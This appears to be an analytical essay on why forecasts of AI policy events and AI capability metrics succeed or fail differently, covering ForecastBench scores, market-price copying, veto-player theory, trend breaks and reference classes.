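ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, has far more questions and divides them into two types. Software writes the "dataset" questions (such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%) from published data series. The "market" questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, says market questions often need judgement about new, one-off events, while forecasters do better on dataset questions by looking up data and calculating base rates. Market questions are therefore roughly similar to questions about policy events, and dataset questions to those about metrics.

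Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, reported the first results from July 2024.

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 0.118 | 0.074 |
| General public's median | 0.153 | 0.089 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not shown market prices | 0.138 | 0.133 |

People scored better on the market questions, while Claude did about equally well on both kinds. However, Karger and colleagues scored forecasts on market questions that were still open against the latest crowd forecast instead of an outcome. A forecaster who agreed with a crowd forecast of 50% scored 0, but would have scored 0.25 against either outcome. The market score of 0.074 therefore leaves out some of the unavoidable error that the dataset score of 0.118 includes.

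The best AI systems have since matched superforecasters overall. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, and in July a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above superforecasters on market questions for the first time. That order fits the idea that AI systems are better at extrapolating data than at judging one-off events.

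Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes that the market questions test such judgement. It cites two of the institute's examples, whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Anyone can answer these from sports or climate data, so Good Judgment calls them dataset questions in disguise. It also objects that the superforecasters gave their answers in 2024 and had little chance to update them. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, which gives it an interest in the dispute, but its point about the two types of question is sound. The dataset group is also mixed, since it includes armed conflict as well as share prices and chess ratings.

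Its other objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown. Dominus (2026) examined this possibility in *The Copier Line*, using more than 423,000 resolved market forecasts. The Brier scores below are converted from the Brier Index that Dominus reports.

| Forecast on market questions | Brier score |
|---|---|
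| Always 50% | 0.25 |
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the market price | 0.235 |
| The same models, with the price | 0.102 |
| The market price, copied unchanged | 0.085 |

These models were barely better than always forecasting 50% when they weren't given the market price, and they still did worse than the price itself when they were. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest. About half the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders regarded the answer as nearly certain. Low scores on market questions therefore come largely from the prices and the choice of questions.

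The published scores also depend on the other questions in the pool. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports a Brier score of about 0.039 for the superforecasters on market questions in April, compared with 0.059 for the best AI system. By August the superforecasters' published score was equivalent to about 0.060, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. Their score rose because ForecastBench adds the pool's average difficulty back to each adjusted score, and that average had risen. This increase is larger than many of the differences between topics in Lu's results.

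Copying a market price helps an AI forecaster only when that price is well informed. The Financial Times tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the system matched the market but did not beat it, and it cited market prices in its written reasoning. In September 2025, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, the market gave it a little over 90%, and the AI system at first gave it somewhat less than 90%. The Fed cut rates, so all three forecasts scored well, with Brier scores of roughly 0.01 or less. The Fed decides on a fixed schedule and traders follow it closely, whereas an AI system forecasting the RAISE Act would have had only thin markets to copy.

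## Why policy forecasts and metric forecasts fail in different ways

Most market prices for federal AI laws look too high, and the EU missed nearly every AI Act date that depended on someone finishing a piece of work. On benchmarks, most of the largest surprises were faster progress than forecasters expected, with exceptions such as SWE-bench Verified, where forecasts were too high. Some of the difference in scores between the two kinds of forecast comes only from how people word the questions.

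### The same knowledge at different thresholds

Suppose a forecaster expects a benchmark score of 40% at the end of next year, with a normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If she is well calibrated, her expected Brier score on a yes-or-no question is p(1 − p), where p is her probability of "yes".

| Question | Her probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
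| Above 40%? | 50% | 0.250 |
| Above 45%? | 31% | 0.213 |
| Above 50%? | 16% | 0.134 |
| Above 55%? | 7% | 0.062 |
| Above 60%? | 2% | 0.022 |

Her score is eleven times better in the last row than in the first, although she knows exactly as much in both. Questions about bills in Congress resemble the last rows because few bills pass. A fair comparison between forecasts about bills and forecasts about benchmarks therefore needs a benchmark question about an equally rare event.

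Skill scores reduce this problem but don't remove it. Suppose that scores on benchmarks of this kind vary around 40% with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that the naive baseline knows only this. The forecaster halves the error to 10 points. Averaging p(1 − p) over all the forecasts she might make, and ignoring the limits at 0% and 100%, gives these skill scores:

| Question | Baseline's probability | Her skill |
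|---|---|---|
| What will the score be? (CRPS) | – | 50% |
| Above 40%? | 50% | 54% |
| Above 75%? | 4% | 40% |

The last row has about the same base rate as bills in Congress, for which Nay's model had a skill of 17% when they were introduced. By the same calculation, a benchmark forecaster with that skill on such a rare event would have cut the baseline's error by about a quarter, from 20 points to 15. The survey medians for 2025 cut the error by two-thirds, but that is relative to "no change", which is easier to beat.

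### One success or every approval

A record score needs only one developer to succeed, whereas a law needs the approval of everyone who can block it. If five developers each have an independent 50% chance of reaching a score by some date, the chance that at least one does is 97%. With the same odds for five political bodies that must all approve a law, the chance that it passes is 3%. The difference remains in practice, although the chances are linked because developers copy each other's methods and politicians bargain with each other.

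The political scientist George Tsebelis calls those who must agree to a policy change "veto players". In the United States they are the House, the Senate and the president, although two-thirds of both chambers can override the president. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) assumes that each player accepts any policy closer to its ideal than the status quo is. A new law is possible only if there is a policy they would all accept.

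For example, suppose the strictness of AI rules is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, with the House's ideal at 3, the Senate's at 5, the president's at 8 and current law at 4. The House would accept only policies between 2 and 4, while the Senate and the president want something above 4, so nothing passes. If an election moves the House's ideal to 3.9, still nothing passes. If it moves the House's ideal to 4.5, a law anywhere between 4 and 5 becomes possible. Public opinion can therefore shift for years without affecting the law, and then a small further shift can change it.

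In Tsebelis's theory, a forecast depends on how far apart the veto players' preferences are as well as how many players there are. In this example, abolishing the Senate would change nothing, because its preferred policy lies between those of the House and the president. The theory also predicts that Democratic control of Congress from January will make major AI laws harder to pass under Trump, except where both sides want to change current law in the same direction.

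Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017), in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, tested the theory on about 5,600 reform measures in 13 countries over two decades. Across all governments, they found no sign that ideological distance between the governing parties reduced the number of reforms. But in coalitions that needed every member party for a majority, going from very little distance to a great deal meant about 5.6 fewer reforms a year, or 32% of the average.

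Knowing about veto players helps a forecaster only a little. In the study by Angelova and colleagues, economic conditions, changes in the government's ideology and a few other variables explained 30.1% of the variation in the number of reforms, by the study's measure. Adding veto players raised this to 31.3%. The study covers parliamentary countries and counts reforms on taxes, labour, welfare and the economy, so it is only indirect evidence about AI bills in the US.

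### Does policy move in jumps?

If veto players block most changes, pressure can build until a large change breaks through. Political scientists call this pattern of long stability and sudden change "punctuated equilibrium". *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) compares it to earthquakes, in which friction holds the plates in place until the stress is too great.

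Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue that if governments adjusted policy gradually, the sizes of the changes would follow a normal distribution. If governments ignore most problems and overreact to a few, there should be many tiny changes, few moderate ones and more extreme ones than a normal distribution would produce. Baumgartner and colleagues measured this with L-kurtosis, which is about 0.12 for a normal distribution and higher for jumpier series. None of their 32 series from the United States, Denmark and Belgium was normally distributed. The table gives some of the US results.

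| US series | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Votes in presidential elections | 0.25 |
| Executive orders | 0.25 |
| Laws | 0.25 |
| House hearings | 0.33 |
| Spending authority by category | 0.48 |
| Total federal spending | 0.54 |

The evidence is strong for budgets but much weaker for laws, which were no jumpier than election results. Executive orders were as jumpy as laws although they need only one signature, so veto players can't be the whole explanation. *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium* (2014) found that the excess of extreme changes holds up well in further tests. Even so, the figures for laws and orders measure how the share of them on each of 19 topics changed from year to year, not how far any law changed policy.

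Baumgartner and colleagues mention imitation as another possible cause of jumps. The sudden spread of state laws on companion chatbots in 2026 fits that explanation. A forecaster who expects the status quo to continue will be right in most years but badly wrong in a year like 2026.

Metrics move most smoothly when they combine many results. That is why Owen's predictions missed the average of a set of language tasks by 6 points but individual tasks by 18. A record on a single benchmark can jump as suddenly as any policy can change, as the MATH record did with Minerva. The size of the largest training run can also depend on one company's decision, much as a bill can depend on one governor's.

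### When the decisive information arrives

New models regularly give forecasters information about metrics. If the monthly changes in a score are independent, a forecast's error shrinks with the square root of the time left, so an error of 10 points a year ahead becomes 5 points at three months and about 3 at one month. The error does not always shrink this way. On MATH, the decisive result came out on the last day.

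Much of the important information about policy events comes from a few developments, such as a committee vote, a new draft or a leak. Until one of these happens, a forecaster may know little more than she did months earlier. Both Nay's forecasts and the market prices for SB 1047 became much more accurate late in the process.

But a lack of news is informative too. If an event is equally likely on any day, has a chance p of happening within a period T, and has not happened when a time s is left, then

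remaining chance = 1 − (1 − p)^(s ÷ T)

The table applies this formula to three questions about US federal policy and compares the result with what forecasters did.

| Question and dates | Earlier forecast | Expected from the passing of time | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption law (Manifold), November 2025 to March 2026 | 38% | 29% | 24% |
| Broad chip controls (RAND), May to July 2025 | 55% | 40% | 56% |
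| AI safety law (Polymarket), 16 May to 3 June 2026 | 30% | 28% | 9% |

Nearly two-thirds of the fall in the preemption market can be explained without any news. RAND's forecasters should have lowered their estimate on chip controls by about 15 points unless they had seen new signs that a rule was coming. They didn't lower it, which made their forecast worse because no broad controls took effect. The Polymarket price, by contrast, fell much further than the passing of time can explain.

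The formula doesn't work when the decision date is predictable. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a day before his deadline, so his silence in the previous weeks was weak evidence of what he would do.

### How accuracy changes with the horizon

Few forecasts of AI policy are old enough to test over many years. The best long-range evidence on political forecasts is *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The table compares their Brier scores with the scores from always forecasting the rate at which the events actually happened.

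| Horizon | Nuclear status: forecasters | Nuclear status: base rate | Borders: forecasters | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The forecasters' scores got worse over longer horizons on both topics, but their skill did not fall steadily. On borders, skill was about a third at 5 and 10 years and about a tenth at 25. On nuclear status, they did no better than the base rate at 5 years but clearly beat it at 10 and 25. Beating these base rates is impressive because nobody could have known them in advance.

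Tetlock and colleagues chose these topics to give forecasters a reasonable chance, since both change slowly and have known warning signs. The results also rest on only 47 participants and few events, as only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. In the larger project that produced these forecasts, experts struggled to beat base rates on policy changes, which are closer to the subject of most AI questions.

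A longer horizon can make a policy question easier. The LEAP experts' median forecasts of a restriction on releasing an AI system are 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. If these probabilities are right, the expected Brier scores are 0.19, 0.25 and 0.19. The question is hardest when the deadline falls near the date by which the event has a 50% chance of happening. With a later deadline, the forecaster no longer needs to know exactly when the government will act.

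For a metric that grows exponentially, an error in the growth rate compounds. A forecast that METR's time horizon would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10-fold, would be too low by a factor of 2.7 after one year and 7.5 after two. On a benchmark with a maximum score, errors shrink again as the best models approach the maximum.

### Breaks in the trend

Extrapolation fails when the process behind a trend changes, as it did when developers adopted reasoning methods around September 2024. METR's time horizon began to grow faster at about that time, and the same methods let OpenAI train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Forecasts based on past trends were therefore too low for capability and too high for training compute.

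A second break seems to have come in 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. After six months at double speed, a forecast based on the old rate would be six months behind. Across METR's range, the lag would be between about two months and a year.

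Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts considerably in response. In August, the forecaster who expected the fastest progress had given a 50% chance that AI could replace a company's human AI researchers before 2029. By November, all of them thought this would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. METR guessed that AI was causing about 80% of the speed-up. If so, the faster rate may not be stable either, since better models could speed up progress further.

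Policy also changes abruptly, but many of these changes come on known dates, such as a new president's inauguration, whereas nobody could have known in advance when reasoning models would arrive.

A new government doesn't always change policy sharply. Baumgartner and colleagues cite a study of the British government's yearly statement of priorities, in which only six of the 27 largest shifts came in a new government's first year. That is about what chance would produce if a new government took office every four or five years. How far the new government is from existing policy may matter more. Angelova and colleagues found about 25% more reforms a year under governments far from existing policy than under those close to it.

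The Biden administration's chip controls were a poor guide to 2025, partly because the Trump administration's position on AI was far from existing policy. Forecasters knew the government had changed but not which of its predecessor's policies it would keep.

### When people react to the forecast or the metric

Unlike hurricanes, politicians and companies can react to forecasts about themselves. Suppose a bill has a 60% chance of passing if nobody expects it to pass, and each 10-point rise in the public forecast provokes enough lobbying to lower that chance by 4 points. Publishing a forecast of 60% would then lower the real chance to 36%. The only forecast that would stay correct after publication is about 43%, the solution to p = 0.6 − 0.4p.

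There is little evidence of how often reactions to a forecast change what happens to an AI bill. A RAISE Act supporter published a post that predicted what Hochul would do and urged readers to call her office, but nobody knows whether the calls had any effect. In the clearest case of a reaction, Wiener responded to an outcome rather than a forecast. After SB 1047 was vetoed, he designed SB 53 to avoid another veto, so the first veto was a poor guide to the later bill's chances.

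AI companies have also begun to react to how fast their models are improving. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that developers must slow down. Two months later Anthropic delayed a pretraining run by six weeks. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

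Such steps seem to have little effect on the trend. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days, because researchers would keep using the previous, only slightly worse model. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they don't confirm each other.

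One governor can stop a bill, but a pause by one company has little effect on a trend that depends on several companies. A limit that applied to all developers would affect the trend much more. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. To forecast benchmark scores, forecasters would then first have to predict whether developers or governments will adopt such a limit.

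A limit on perplexity could also make the metric less meaningful. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) object in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could game the limit, for instance by building a very capable model that never uses the letter "Z". The model's measured perplexity would be worse, but it would be no less capable. A forecast of perplexity could then be accurate but a poor guide to what the models can do.

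### Do policy events have better reference classes?

The comparison so far suggests that metrics are easier to forecast, but there is a good argument that policy is easier. Legislatures have handled many thousands of bills, and governors sign or veto hundreds every year, so a forecaster can look up how often each outcome occurs. AI progress has no comparable set of past cases, so base rates should be more useful for forecasting policy than AI capabilities.

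The table shows how rules based on past cases would have done on some of the outcomes discussed earlier. The figure for chip controls assumes that new rounds keep coming at the average rate of the previous three.

| Outcome | Forecast from past cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Law regulating AI systems in 2025 (US Congress) | No law | No law |
| SB 53 | 85% chance of a signature | Signed |
| SB 1047 | 85% chance of a signature | Vetoed |
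| Broad chip controls, May to December 2025 | 44% chance | None |
| SWE-bench Verified, start of 2026 | 87% | 80.9% |
| MATH record, June 2022 | About 7% | 50.3% |
| Growth of METR's time horizon in 2026 | 3.6 times a year | About 10 times a year |

Congress's inaction, SB 53, and the two large misses on MATH and METR's time horizon support the argument. SB 1047, the chip controls, and the fairly small miss on SWE-bench Verified count against it. These are some of the most notable cases, so counting them would prove little.

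The argument works best for ordinary bills. Newsom's veto rate, for example, has recently been more stable than almost any AI trend. But people rarely ask forecasters about ordinary bills. For a disputed AI bill, the choice of reference class can determine the forecast, as it did for the Colorado chatbot bill.

Metrics also have reference classes, such as a benchmark's own history or the rise of scores on earlier benchmarks. For instance, forecasters could have seen from the earlier jump on LAMBADA that scores on MATH might jump too.

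If AI progress lacks good reference classes, specialist knowledge should also help more in forecasting AI than in forecasting politics. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament fits that prediction, since AI experts assigned more than twice as much probability to the actual AI results as superforecasters did. But specialists can have an advantage in politics too. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, experts on nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.03 on their subject, compared with 0.06 for the other forecasters, though experts on borders did no better than non-experts.
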